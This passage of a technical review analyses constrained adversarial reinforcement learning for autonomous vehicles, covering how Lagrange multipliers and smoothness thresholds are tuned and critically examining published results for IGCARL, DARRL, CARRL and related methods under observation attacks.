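| 0.00005 | 0.45 | 3.6 million | +6 m/s² |
| 0.0005 | 4.5 | 360,000 | +6 m/s² |
| 0.005 | 45 | 36,000 | −2 m/s² |

With the published step size, the bound would not change the car's choice. A larger excess would raise λ in proportion. The result also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common choice for neural networks, rescales each update to roughly the step size however large the excess is, so it would bring λ to about 4.5 with the published step size.

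The effect of a smoothness threshold depends on the units of the actions. If the policy outputs accelerations in m/s², a threshold of 0.01 on the squared difference allows a root-mean-square difference of 0.1 m/s², less than 1% of the car's acceleration range. Many implementations rescale actions to run from −1 to 1, so that 1 stands for 7.6 m/s². The same threshold then allows a difference of 0.76 m/s².

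As an example of a successful constraint, Fan and colleagues describe an attack that changes braking from −5 to −6 m/s². If the actions were the same at all other observations, this change could occur at 1% of observations with unscaled actions and 58% with rescaled actions.

Rescaling also affects λ. A policy with an average squared difference of 0.11 in m/s² exceeds the threshold by 0.1, so λ rises to 0.45 as before. After rescaling, the same policy has an average squared difference of 0.0019, which is below the threshold, and λ stays at 0.

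A much less stable policy might have an acceleration that jumps by 11 m/s² at one observation in ten. If the policy did not respond to the penalty, λ would reach 54 without rescaling, and the penalty for each jump would be about 6,600 points. The maximum discounted return in an episode is 26 points. With rescaled actions, λ would reach only 0.9, and the penalty for the same jump would be 1.9 points. Rescaling divides the squared difference by 58, which slows the growth of λ and reduces the penalty at any given λ.

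A designer can avoid this confusion by choosing a tolerable difference in physical units and then converting it to a threshold. A root-mean-square difference of 0.5 m/s² corresponds to a threshold of 0.25 for unscaled actions and 0.0043 for rescaled ones.

### Two designs for lane changes

The group behind the on-ramp method described earlier has published one algorithm with a multiplier and one with fixed weights. *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents the one with a multiplier. A car on a highway chooses between keeping its lane, moving left and moving right, while a standard car-following model controls its speed. The attack multiplies the readings by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and shifts them by up to 0.05. It finds the worst combination by Bayesian optimisation, which tries some perturbations, fits a statistical model to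 their effects and uses the model to choose the next one to try. This needs no gradients, but it maximises the average effect on a batch, so the whole batch gets the same perturbation.

The constrained quantity c is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the clean and perturbed action probabilities, added up over two successive observations. Its threshold is 0.0001. The λ-weighted penalty appears both in the critic's target and in the objective that the policy maximises:

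critic's target: r + γ · Σ π(a|o_next) · [ Q(o_next, a) − λc ]

policy's objective: Σ π(a|o) · [ Q(o, a) − λc ]

where both sums run over the three actions. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the penalty in each formula is simply λc. It affects the policy update only if the gradient passes through c to the policy's parameters. An implementer who treats c as a stored number removes the direct penalty without any error message.

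In the critic's target, the penalties add up over time. The critic learns the return minus λ times the discounted sum of future divergences, so the policy learns to avoid traffic situations in which its decisions are easy to change. A penalty in the policy's objective alone smooths decisions in the situations the car happens to reach. On the other hand, the same λ carries more weight in the critic: with γ = 0.95, a steady divergence counts up to 19 times. Each change in λ also makes the critic's existing estimates out of date. (The list of settings includes a "decay factor λ" of 0.95, which is probably the discount factor and has nothing to do with the multiplier.)

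The algorithm updates the multiplier λ once per block of driving steps, with a step size of 0.0005. A Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 0.69, so c is at most 1.39, and λ takes at least 1,440 updates to rise from 0 to 1. If a block is one episode of 200 steps, that is at least 288,000 driving steps. In practice it would take far longer, because the divergences that He and colleagues measured for plain SAC were hundreds of times smaller than the maximum. Unless λ starts well above zero, it would probably stay small.

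The second design, by He, Huang and Lv (2023), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, has no threshold and no multiplier. The car can also accelerate and brake. A learned adversary produces an observation error that changes the car's action probabilities as much as possible, and also a set of action probabilities with a low value, which stands for unfavourable changes in the environment. The method adds the following term to the critic's target and to the policy's objective:

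β · [ α · V_adv − (1 − α) · D_JS ]

Here V_adv is the average of the critic's values under the adversary's action probabilities, and D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the car's clean and perturbed action probabilities. The weight on smoothness is β(1 − α) and the weight on the adversarial value is βα, so raising α alone shifts weight from smoothness to the adversarial value. Weights of 0.095 on smoothness and 0.005 on the adversarial value require β = 0.1 and α = 0.05.

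The weight on value has to be very small. He, Huang and Lv argue that the critic converges because the extra term is part of the reward, but V_adv contains the critic's own estimates. Suppose every action has the same value, the reward is always 1 and γ = 0.99. Leaving out the smoothness term, the value Q then satisfies

Q = 1 + γ · (1 + αβ) · Q

The solution is 100 when αβ = 0 and 198 when αβ = 0.005, and from about αβ = 0.01 the estimates grow without limit. Choosing weights that keep γ(1 + αβ) clearly below 1 avoids this growth.

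He and colleagues use a safety mask in addition to the weights to prevent collisions. The mask sets the probability of accelerating to zero when the vehicle ahead is closer than a minimum safe distance, and it rules out lane changes in a similar way. Unlike a penalty on an average, it applies to every decision. However, it depends on correct distances, so an attacker who can distort its inputs may make a dangerous action look safe.

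### Overshoot and oscillation

Unlike a fixed weight, a multiplier λ can overshoot. It keeps rising as long as C exceeds the threshold, so it peaks just as the policy first satisfies the constraint. If the policy responds slowly, λ is much too high by then.

Suppose, as a simple model, that C would settle at 1/(1 + λ) if λ stayed constant, and that each policy update moves C a fifth of the way to that value. C starts at 1 and λ at 0. The threshold is 0.2, so the correct λ is 4.

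| | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 1 with a proportional term of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C after 5 updates | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| C after 10 updates | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C after 20 updates | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Highest λ | 4.7 | 15.1 | 4.8 |

With a step of 5, the policy meets the threshold after 10 updates, but by then λ has passed 15, and it doesn't fall back below 4 until update 36. During most of that time the policy is much smoother than necessary and probably gives up return for no benefit. λ then falls slightly too low, and C rises above the threshold again.

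The last column uses a PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. It sets

λ = max( 0, K_I · (sum of past excesses) + K_P · (current excess) + K_D · (latest change in C) )

An ordinary multiplier has only the first of these terms. The proportional term raises λ as soon as a violation occurs and disappears when the violation ends. The derivative term raises λ while C is increasing, even before C reaches the threshold, but it also amplifies noise in the estimate of C. In the model, the proportional term at first brings C down almost as fast as the larger step does, with hardly any overshoot. However, the designer has to tune up to three coefficients instead of one step size. Liu and colleagues build all the methods in their main comparison on a PID-controlled version of PPO from Stooke and colleagues (2020), so the comparison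 does not show how much the controller itself helps.

A strict threshold makes overshoot worse because λ falls more slowly than it rises. When C is a distance or a collision count, it cannot be negative, so λ can fall by at most ηd per update. If the car averages 0.5 predicted collisions during its first 10,000 updates, with η = 0.005 and d = 0.01, λ rises to 24.5. Even if C then stayed at zero, λ would need 490,000 updates to return to zero.

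Some oscillation comes from the limited choice of actions rather than the step size. With a threshold of 0.02 collisions, none of the four accelerations meets the threshold exactly. While λ is below 18, the car chooses +1, which causes 0.03 collisions, and λ rises. Above 18, it chooses −2, which causes 0.008, and λ falls. Collisions average 0.02 over time, but the final policy depends on when training stops. The remedy is to save policies at intervals and keep the best one that meets the threshold on new observations.

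### Thresholds that no policy can meet

If no policy can meet the threshold, λ rises until it reaches its cap or training ends, and the return counts for less and less. With d₁ = 0.001 in the driving example, the excess over the threshold is only 0.001 when the car brakes at −5, so λ may rise too slowly for the designer to notice the problem in a short run.

A policy can always meet a smoothness threshold by ignoring its observations, which makes the squared difference zero, but such a policy may be useless. In Bossens's path-finding experiments, some agents met their constraint by avoiding costly squares but never reached the goal. Capping the multiplier λ limits this problem, because λ acts as a fixed weight once it reaches the cap.

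### Adding constraints after the task

Early in training, a car crashes because it has not yet learned to drive. If the multiplier is already active, these crashes count as violations and can raise its weight for the rest of training. The added weight favors standing still, which avoids most collisions. A strong smoothness penalty can similarly keep a new policy from learning to act differently at different distances.

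A warm-up avoids both problems. The designer trains the policy with λ = 0 until its clean return levels off, sets the threshold near the current value of C, and then lowers the threshold in stages to the target. This leaves less time for λ to rise, so its step size has to be larger. If the warm-up takes half of the 90,000 steps, the step size published by Fan and colleagues raises λ to only 0.225 when C stays 0.1 above the threshold.

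The experimental evidence for delaying the constraint is indirect, because it comes from studies that gradually strengthen the attack instead. Liu and colleagues increase the perturbation budget gradually, as do several of the methods described earlier. Bossens found smoother training in one path-finding task when the adversary became harder step by step, although that adversary changed the agent's movements, not its observations. A warm-up also suits only simulators, where early crashes do no harm, since a real vehicle that learns on the road needs its limits from the first step.

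### A tuning order

1. Fix the scale of the actions and rewards, and convert each threshold from physical units.
2. Train without constraints and record C. This gives the excess that λ will have to remove.
3. Try a few fixed weights, each ten times the last, on one constraint at a time. The weight at which C passes the threshold is a first estimate of the λ required, and the runs also show how much return it costs.
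4. Choose η so that λ can reach this estimate in about a tenth of the training. For a λ of 20, an excess of 0.1 and 90,000 updates, η = 20 / (9,000 × 0.1) ≈ 0.022, over 400 times the published step.
5. Combine the constraints and check both multipliers again, because a smoother policy may also cause fewer collisions and need a smaller λ for the value bound.

The log should show λ, C, the clean return and the largest single values behind the average in C. The following patterns call for different corrections:

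| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| λ stays at 0 and C is far below the threshold | Loose threshold or wrong units | Recalculate the threshold |
| λ rises slowly and C hardly changes | Step too small | Raise η tenfold |
| λ and C swing up and down, with the peaks of λ after those of C | Step too large | Lower η or add a proportional term |
| C is far below the threshold but λ remains high | Early violations | Reset λ and start it later |
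| Clean return stays low from the beginning | Constraint active too early | Add a warm-up |
| λ keeps rising and C levels off above the threshold | Threshold out of reach | Loosen the threshold or check the critic |
| C meets the threshold but a few single values are very large | Rare failures hidden by the average | Penalise the largest values separately |

If λ keeps rising while C stays flat, λ may still be too small or the threshold may be out of reach. A short run with λ fixed at a hundred times its current value helps distinguish the two. If C falls, λ needs a larger update step, but if C stays flat, raising λ further is unlikely to help.

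## Both constraints in one system: an unprotected left turn

Several of the examples above come from IGCARL (intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning), a driving system by Fan and colleagues. It trains a car under both a value bound and a smoothness constraint while a learned adversary distorts the car's observations. Under strong attacks, the car completed its left turn far more often than cars trained with other methods. The experiments don't show how much of this improvement came from the constraints and how much from training against the adversary.

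### The junction

The car has to turn left across oncoming traffic that does not stop for it. *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) describes the group's left-turn scenario as a junction without traffic lights. The traffic runs in the simulator SUMO, where a new vehicle appears with probability 0.5 per second and drives at up to 15 m/s. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, and the car fails if it crashes or does not reach its lane in that time.

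*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, uses an observation of 26 numbers for this junction because it also includes each neighbouring vehicle's direction of travel. The car earns reward for speed and loses 1 for a collision, but gets no bonus for finishing the turn.

### An adversary with its own reward

IGCARL rewards the adversary only for collisions, so it is a general-sum game, in which each side has its own reward, rather than a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) tried a similar idea earlier in driving, using a "semi-competitive" game, and found that its adversary captured meaningful disturbances better.

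A zero-sum adversary's gain from slowing the car down, rather than making it crash, depends on when the episode ends. A 180 m route takes 15 one-second steps at 12 m/s and 20 steps at 9 m/s, and the car earns 12 points either way (15 × 0.8 or 20 × 0.6). If the episode ends when the car reaches its lane, a short delay barely reduces its total, apart from the effect of discounting. The earlier figure of 8 points for ten steps at a standstill assumes that the car never makes up the lost distance. If the adversary holds the car at a standstill until the time limit, the car loses all 12 points, whereas it loses only 7 in a crash halfway. A zero-sum adversary that could do this would gain more from it than from a crash, so rewarding only collisions does change what the adversary learns.

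The change also has a drawback. For a fixed policy, a perfect zero-sum adversary finds the lowest return that any attack within the budget can cause. A perfect collision-seeking adversary finds the most collisions, but not necessarily the lowest return, so a car that avoids collisions under it could still stand at the junction for the whole episode under a different attack. Fan and colleagues did not train a zero-sum version of IGCARL for comparison.

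### From a target acceleration to a false reading

The gradient search that turns the adversary's target acceleration, a_adv, into a perturbation δ is called the basic iterative method. It minimises

J(δ) = ‖a_adv − π(o + δ)‖²

Each of its 50 steps has size ε/50, so δ can just reach the edge of the budget if every step goes in the same direction.

Suppose the driving policy from the earlier example, a = 220x − 71, faces an oncoming vehicle 30 m away, and the adversary has a perturbation budget of 0.05. Without the attack, the car would brake at −5 m/s². The adversary's target is +6 m/s². Each attack step adds 10 cm to the measured distance and 0.22 m/s² to the acceleration. After 50 steps, the measured distance is 35 m and the car accelerates at +6 m/s².

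Fan and colleagues say their update is meant to decrease J, but as printed it moves δ in the direction that increases J. In the example, this would shrink the reading by 10 cm per step, and after 12 steps the car would be braking with full force. Wei and colleagues print the same update with a minus sign, so the plus sign in Fan and colleagues' version is probably a misprint.

Copying it into code could do more damage than a weak attack. A learning adversary would learn to select braking in order to make the car accelerate. Its critic would then predict many collisions for braking, and the value bound, which uses that critic to evaluate the car's own actions, would discourage the car from braking. The attack would still look effective, so the error could go unnoticed. The car's 100% success on clean observations suggests that the original code did not have this fault.

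### One training iteration

Suppose the car is travelling at 8 m/s in the situation just described and decides once a second.

1. The adversary reads the true observation and picks a target of +6 m/s².
2. The gradient search finds the false reading of 35 m. The car accelerates at +6 and reaches 14 m/s.
3. The car earns 14/15 = 0.93. It has not crashed yet, so the adversary earns 0. The training code stores the step with both the true and the false observation, because the smoothness constraint compares them.
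4. The adversary's two critics learn from this step. If the lower of their estimates for the next step is 0.9 collisions, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89, leaving out the bonus for randomness. The adversary's policy then moves towards targets with high estimates.
5. The car's two critics learn too. The car is about to crash, so the lower of their next estimates might be −0.4, which gives a target of 0.93 − 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.54.
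6. The car's policy changes to raise its own critics' lower estimate, minus λ₁ times the collisions that the adversary's critics predict for the clean action, minus λ₂ times the squared difference between the clean and perturbed actions.
7. The multipliers change last. If the car's actions agree at the other 127 observations in the batch of 128, the average squared difference is 121/128 = 0.945. That exceeds the threshold by 0.935, and λ₂ rises by 0.00005 × 0.935, or about 0.00005.

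The published equations do not specify how often each side of this loop learns, whereas Wei and colleagues alternate between training the car and training the adversary. The equations also include a separate value network for the adversary that no other update uses.

Step 6 contains a more important ambiguity. The printed update evaluates the car's action with the symbols that Fan and colleagues reserve for the clean observation and the clean action. Taken literally, this means that the return improves only the clean action, and that the smoothness constraint is the only term that acts directly on the car's response to false readings. Robustness would then depend heavily on λ₂, which grows very slowly with the published step size. If the update instead uses the perturbed observation and action, as in the follow-up's equations, the car can learn to withstand attacks even when both multipliers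 are near zero. An implementer should settle which version to use before tuning either constraint.

### The competing methods

Fan and colleagues compared IGCARL with six other methods. PPO, SAC and TD3 (a refinement of DDPG with two critics) have no defence. SAC_Lag adds a safety constraint to SAC using a Lagrange multiplier, and FNI is a safe-driving method inspired by how the brain processes fear. Neither accounts for attacks on observations.

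The only competitor designed for such attacks is DARRL, from *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024). Its attacker also tries to cause collisions, using Bayesian optimisation and single gradient steps, but chooses each perturbation without planning ahead. Its defender maximises the return while keeping the attacked policy and the attacked cost within set bounds.

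DARRL therefore already limits both the change in the policy and the harm, so a comparison between IGCARL and DARRL is between two constrained training methods. The clearest difference is that IGCARL's adversary learns to plan over many steps. IGCARL also applies its value bound to the action on the clean observation, while DARRL bounds the cost under attack.

### Success rates and speeds

The first table gives the percentage of successful episodes under IGCARL's type of adversary. The published ± figures appear to be standard deviations between training runs.

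| Method | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 41.3 ± 31.5 | 3.5 ± 0.8 | 1.0 ± 0.5 |
| SAC | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.2 ± 0.5 | 35.4 ± 19.8 | 6.5 ± 7.0 |
| TD3 | 74.4 ± 15.1 | 57.0 ± 22.1 | 3.4 ± 1.7 | 5.3 ± 0.6 |
| SAC_Lag | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 98.5 ± 0.8 | 16.8 ± 1.3 | 4.8 ± 3.7 |
| FNI | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 90.4 ± 2.5 | 50.3 ± 0.7 | 7.0 ± 0.5 |
| DARRL | 98.5 ± 3.4 | 97.4 ± 2.5 | 57.3 ± 23.3 | 68.2 ± 2.3 |
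| IGCARL | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 96.0 ± 4.0 | 74.5 ± 1.3 | 87.2 ± 1.8 |

At a budget of 0.05, IGCARL succeeded in 87.2% of episodes and DARRL in 68.2%, a difference of 19 percentage points, or 27.9% of DARRL's rate. Fan and colleagues report an improvement of "at least 27.9%", but this holds only for the two larger budgets. At 0.01, plain SAC, SAC_Lag and DARRL did slightly better than IGCARL. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a designer who expects only small sensor errors has no reason here to prefer IGCARL to plain SAC.

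For most methods, nearly every failure was a collision. But at 0.03, TD3 crashed in 45% of episodes and succeeded in 3%, so about half ended with neither a crash nor a success. A collision-seeking adversary can evidently also leave a car stuck.

The mean speeds, in m/s, show what the robustness cost:

| Method | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 13.05 ± 0.08 | 13.17 ± 0.29 | 13.62 ± 0.02 | 13.67 ± 0.04 |
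| SAC | 13.11 ± 0.08 | 13.09 ± 0.14 | 13.58 ± 0.03 | 13.36 ± 0.53 |
| TD3 | 13.04 ± 0.17 | 12.39 ± 0.33 | 8.20 ± 0.03 | 11.79 ± 2.90 |
| SAC_Lag | 13.12 ± 0.04 | 13.11 ± 0.22 | 13.56 ± 0.01 | 12.33 ± 2.25 |
| FNI | 12.76 ± 0.08 | 12.99 ± 0.03 | 13.45 ± 0.03 | 13.63 ± 0.04 |
| DARRL | 12.78 ± 0.13 | 12.70 ± 0.11 | 12.67 ± 0.66 | 13.08 ± 0.28 |
| IGCARL | 12.57 ± 0.25 | 12.53 ± 0.47 | 12.71 ± 0.26 | 12.79 ± 0.32 |

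On clean observations, IGCARL was the slowest method, about 4% slower than SAC and SAC_Lag. Fan and colleagues report a 2.5% loss compared with SAC_Lag, but that figure matches IGCARL's speed under attack at 0.05, not its speed on clean observations. Speed under attack is a poor measure of efficiency, because PPO was fastest at 0.05 even though it crashed in 99% of its episodes there.

The text and the table are also inconsistent about TD3. Fan and colleagues write that all three undefended methods succeeded in more than 90% of clean episodes, but TD3's success rate in the table is only 74.4%.

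### How reliable the lead is

Fan and colleagues evaluated each policy over 200 episodes but do not give the number of training runs. With 200 episodes, each run's success rate is a multiple of 0.5%, and the reported averages are consistent with five runs with no attack and at an attack strength of 0.01, four at 0.03 and three at 0.05. If so, the 19-point lead at 0.05 comes from only three runs of each method. The lead is still about eleven times its standard error, so differences between runs are unlikely to explain it.

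The lead at 0.03 is less certain because DARRL's runs varied so much that the 17-point difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error. IGCARL's small advantage over DARRL on clean observations comes from a single DARRL run. DARRL's average of 98.5 and spread of 3.35 over five clean runs are possible only if four runs succeeded in every episode and one succeeded in 92.5% of episodes.

More strangely, IGCARL and DARRL both did better at a budget of 0.05 than at 0.03, which Fan and colleagues do not explain. Any perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so a perfect attacker could never do worse against the same policy with the larger budget. If Fan and colleagues tested the same IGCARL policies at both budgets, the adversary at 0.05 missed attacks that would have held the success rate to about 74.5% or lower, and the reported 87.2% overstates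 the policies' robustness. If they trained separate policies for each budget, the numbers need not conflict, but it is unclear which policies produced the clean results.

IGCARL's car trained against this type of adversary, while DARRL's trained against one-step attacks. Fan and colleagues do not state whether they trained a new adversary against each finished policy. If they reused the one from IGCARL's training, part of IGCARL's lead could come from overfitting to that adversary.

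### Where the gain comes from

Fan and colleagues report no numerical experiment that removes either constraint. They illustrate both with scenes from the left turn, including one in which an attack turns braking into acceleration when the smoothness constraint is missing. These scenes show what each constraint should do but not how often it makes a difference. Measuring that would require testing a car without the constraints against the same learned adversary.

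The constraints may have had little effect on the policy, because the published step size could have kept the multipliers too small for the penalties to matter much. It is also doubtful that the adversary's critic accurately evaluates the car's own actions. The gain at 0.05 could then come almost entirely from training against a stronger adversary. It is equally possible that the multipliers started high or that the code scales the losses differently, in which case the constraints may have been essential. The published settings do not rule out either explanation.

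The paper contains no training curves, so the claim that the constraints make learning stable has only indirect support. IGCARL's success rate varied much less between runs than DARRL's at 0.03, only slightly less at 0.05, and somewhat more at 0.01. Curves of the clean success rate during training, with and without the constraints, would show whether the policy drifted and recovered or never drifted.

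Released code could answer several of these questions, but the public listing for Fan and colleagues' preprint has no link to code. The latest version listed is a revision of 8 November 2025.

### Other attacks and other traffic

Fan and colleagues also examined one episode step by step, with the same random seed for every method and a budget of 0.05. SAC and SAC_Lag behaved erratically in the first ten steps, before the car entered the junction, and the attack changed their actions immediately. FNI and DARRL were steadier then. All four crashed in the junction between about steps 15 and 20, after a series of small changes put the car in danger. IGCARL's actions hardly changed during the first 14 steps, and it completed the turn. A single seed cannot show how typical this episode is.

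IGCARL was reportedly also more robust to a one-step gradient attack, used in place of the learned adversary. This is weak evidence that the car is safe, because the test measures the local sensitivity that the smoothness constraint directly reduces.

The random-noise test drew perturbations from a sphere with a radius of 0.05. IGCARL's action changed by at most 0.15, while DARRL's occasionally changed by more than 0.2. This noise is much weaker than an attack with a budget of 0.05, because the radius limits the combined size of all 26 errors. A typical error in one measurement is about 0.05/√26 ≈ 0.01, a fifth of what the attack allows for each measurement.

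The units of these changes are not stated, but Fan and colleagues warn that changes like DARRL's could make the ride unpleasant, which hints that the actions are rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A change of 0.2 on that scale is 1.5 m/s², whereas a change of 0.2 m/s² would barely be noticeable. If the actions are rescaled, the smoothness threshold of 0.01 is the looser of the two versions calculated earlier.

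In the last test, the car drove in lighter and heavier traffic than it had trained in. Fan and colleagues give the arrival probabilities as 0.03 and 0.07 per second, but these are probably misprints for 0.3 and 0.7. Both printed values would mean far less traffic than the 0.5 used in training, and Wei and colleagues test the junction at 0.3 and 0.7. At an attack budget of 0.01, all methods coped with the change. Under stronger attacks, FNI's success rate fell from about 80% in the lighter traffic to below 10% in the heavier traffic, while IGCARL and DARRL stayed fairly stable. IGCARL's largest lead over DARRL was about 10%, down from 19 points at the training density.

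### A successor without the value bound

The follow-up by Wei and colleagues keeps the smoothness constraint and drops the value bound. Their method, CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning), also limits the adversary to five attacks per episode, so that it has to save them for critical moments. CARRL stores the car's attacked and clean steps in separate buffers and draws equally from the two for each training batch.

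The smoothness constraint now applies only to attacked steps. Clean steps have a difference of zero, so including them would lower the average. If the adversary attacks 5 steps out of 30 and training samples all steps equally, a threshold of 0.1 on the overall average would allow an average of 0.6 on the attacked steps. CARRL applies its threshold, a KL divergence of 0.1, to the attacked steps.

CARRL's car succeeded in every clean episode and crashed in only 4.4% of episodes at a budget of 0.05. But its mean clean speed was 10.98 m/s, 15% slower than PPO's 12.97, so it gave up much more clean performance for its robustness than IGCARL did. The two systems' collision rates are not comparable, because IGCARL's adversary had no limit on the number of attacks, and Wei and colleagues did not include IGCARL in their tests.

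They did train a variant of CARRL under attack at every step, which is closer to IGCARL's training. This variant had clearly more collisions than CARRL, even on clean observations. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the lack of clean training data. Since the variant kept the smoothness constraint, that constraint alone was not enough to protect clean driving. IGCARL trained under similar attacks and never crashed on clean observations, as one would expect if its value bound worked as intended. But the two systems differ in too many other ways to establish that the value bound explains the difference, and Wei and colleagues did not test CARRL without its constraint either.

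The follow-up also shows how much results on this junction depend on the details of training. With no attacker and the same traffic density, DARRL's success rate fell from 98.5% in the first paper to 81.7% in the second, and SAC's fell from 100% to 89.2%. DARRL's 17-point drop between two papers from the same group is almost as large as IGCARL's lead over DARRL.

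## Effects on stability and clean performance in other experiments

Besides the left turn, researchers have tested similar constraints on simulated robots, teams of agents in a grid, motorway driving and recorded data. A comparison isolates the effect of a constraint only if the two policies differ in nothing else, including the amount of training and how the researchers chose the final policy. Few published comparisons meet that standard, and the results of those that do vary by task.

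### Attacks that raise the reward

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest comparison. They trained a simulated car, drone and four-legged robot on two tasks each, and kept the reward separate from a cost that counts safety violations. In the run task, a robot earns reward for speed and incurs a cost at every step where it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the circle task, it earns reward for following a circle, but part of the circle lies outside the permitted area. Training allowed an average cost of 5 per episode.

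Breaking the rules pays in both tasks. A policy that earns more than the best permitted policy must exceed the cost limit, since otherwise it would itself be the best permitted policy. An attack that pushes the reward above that level therefore makes the robot unsafe. Liu and colleagues built one attacker on this idea and another that raises the cost directly. Both search within the perturbation budget for a false observation o′, but they maximise different estimates:

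reward attack: Q_r(o, π(o′))

cost attack: Q_c(o, π(o′))

Here Q_r predicts future reward and Q_c predicts future cost. In the run task, the reward attack on the undefended car raised the reward from 561 to 625 and the cost from 0.2 to 184 in a 200-step episode, so an operator who watched only the reward would have seen an improvement. An attack that minimised the reward lowered it to 497 but caused no violations.

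The reward attack caused more violations than the cost attack in four of the six combinations of robot and task. Liu and colleagues suggest that the better attack depends on which of the two critics is more accurate.

### Smoothing compared with training on attacks

The main experiment used PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on the cost. One version had no defence, and another added SA-PPO's smoothness penalty. A third had no such penalty but collected all its experience under the reward attack, so its cost limit was a value bound on behaviour under attack.

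All versions shared the same code and settings. Liu and colleagues trained each version with five seeds and ran every policy for 50 episodes per attack. Each cell below gives the clean reward, then the highest average cost under any of five attacks.

| Robot and task | No defence | Smoothness penalty | Training on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 561, cost 184 | 534, cost 14 | 498, cost 0.04 |
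| Drone, run | 346, cost 79 | 339, cost 57 | 226, cost 6.6 |
| Ant, run | 703, cost 121 | 700, cost 123 | 596, cost 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 447, cost 89 | 436, cost 126 | 275, cost 2.2 |
| Drone, circle | 707, cost 42 | 600, cost 73 | 358, cost 12 |
| Ant, circle | 187, cost 81 | 198, cost 82 | 123, cost 5.7 |

The smoothness penalty usually lowered clean reward only slightly, but it clearly improved safety only for the car in the run task. For the car and the drone in the circle task, the highest cost under attack rose. Training on attacks reduced the cost on every task and kept it below 5 on three of them, but it also lowered clean reward by 11% to 49%.

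Part of that loss comes from a safety margin. In the run task, the attack-trained car drove more slowly on clean observations, so an attack that sped it up did not push it over the speed limit. Under the reward attack, it earned 552, close to the undefended car's clean reward, and still broke almost no rules.

A bound that Liu and colleagues prove helps explain why smoothing protected the robots so poorly. If an adversary perturbs a single observation, the expected future cost rises by at most

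2Lε · C · ( p + γ/(1 − γ) )

where L limits how fast the action probabilities change with the observation, measured in total variation, C is the largest cost in one step, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state next. The experiments used γ = 0.995. With C = 1 and Lε = 0.01, the bound is about 4. A policy that shifts only 1% of its action probability in response to one false reading could therefore, as far as the bound guarantees, use up most of the permitted cost of 5.

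Liu and colleagues also combined the smoothness penalty with the reward attack and the cost attack. In four of these 12 training set-ups, the policy earned less than 30% of an undefended policy's clean reward, and in three of those four it earned less than 1 point. Training on the same attacks without the penalty never failed this way, so the penalty made learning less stable.

The driving example illustrates their explanation. The car brakes when the oncoming vehicle is 30 m away, but a false reading of 35 m would make it accelerate and earn more reward. The penalty uses the clean action as the target, so it trains the car to brake at 35 m too. When the true distance is 35 m, the attack then picks a false reading of 40 m, and the penalty trains the car to brake there as well. Because the reward attack always picks the more rewarding action, the penalty keeps pushing the policy towards the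 less rewarding one. The usual attack picks the largest change in either direction, so it doesn't have this bias.

### Several changes at once

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) reports much better results from combining smoothing with attacked observations. Four agents share one policy and must reach their goals on an 8×8 grid within 64 steps. Each agent sees a 5×5 window with separate maps of obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal, giving 75 binary inputs in total. One wrong move can block a neighbour and jam the whole team.

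The training recipe, Adv-PPO, starts from a trained PPO policy and makes four changes:

1. It perturbs the observations in about 30% of each batch. A frozen copy of the original policy determines the perturbations.
2. It adds SA-PPO's smoothness penalty, with a five-step search and a budget of 0.15. The weight of this state-adversarial term is zero for the first 5% of training, rises over the next 15%, and then stays at 0.8.
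3. It adds a cheaper penalty of the same kind for random noise of up to 0.08 per input.
4. It keeps the policy that does best on attacked validation episodes.

A second recipe adds another smoothness term, MACER, which rewards the policy for choosing the same action on most noisy copies of an observation. The table gives the percentage of agents that reached their goals. The attacked columns cover 21 settings, including gradient attacks, sensor noise and missing input maps.

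| Method | Clean | Average under attack | Worst attack setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0 ± 0.8 | 94.8 ± 0.3 | 77.5 ± 6.0 |

The clean scores are practically equal. With 30 episodes of four agents, 95.8% and 96.7% correspond to 115 and 116 agents out of 120. (The abstract speaks of a clean cost of one percentage point for Adv-PPO, but the table shows a gain.)

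The size of the robustness gain is less certain. Ahmed attributes PPO's 2.5% to a single gradient step with a budget of 0.20. In a separate check with the same budget, PPO scored 72.5% under a ten-step gradient search with five restarts, which should be at least as good at changing actions as the single step. Adv-PPO scored 79.2% in that check, and its lead over PPO grew from 7 points to 26 at a budget of 0.30. Either the longer search misses strong attacks or the 2.5% comes from a different attack.

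Ahmed never removes the four changes one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Adv-PPO started from a PPO policy that had already trained for the same number of simulator steps, so it had more training in total than that policy. The choice of checkpoint also affected the results. Choosing by clean success usually gave an early, fragile policy, whereas choosing by attacked success gave a later one with slightly lower clean reward and much better results under the worst attack.

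The comparison between the two recipes has a similar problem, because the MACER version trained for another 50,000 steps, with more attacked observations and a larger bonus for random actions. Ahmed ran this extra stage with three seeds, and each beat Adv-PPO in the worst setting, at 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. But all three started from the same Adv-PPO policy, from a single training run, so the spread between them understates how much results would vary if the whole procedure were repeated.

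### Smoothness and exploration

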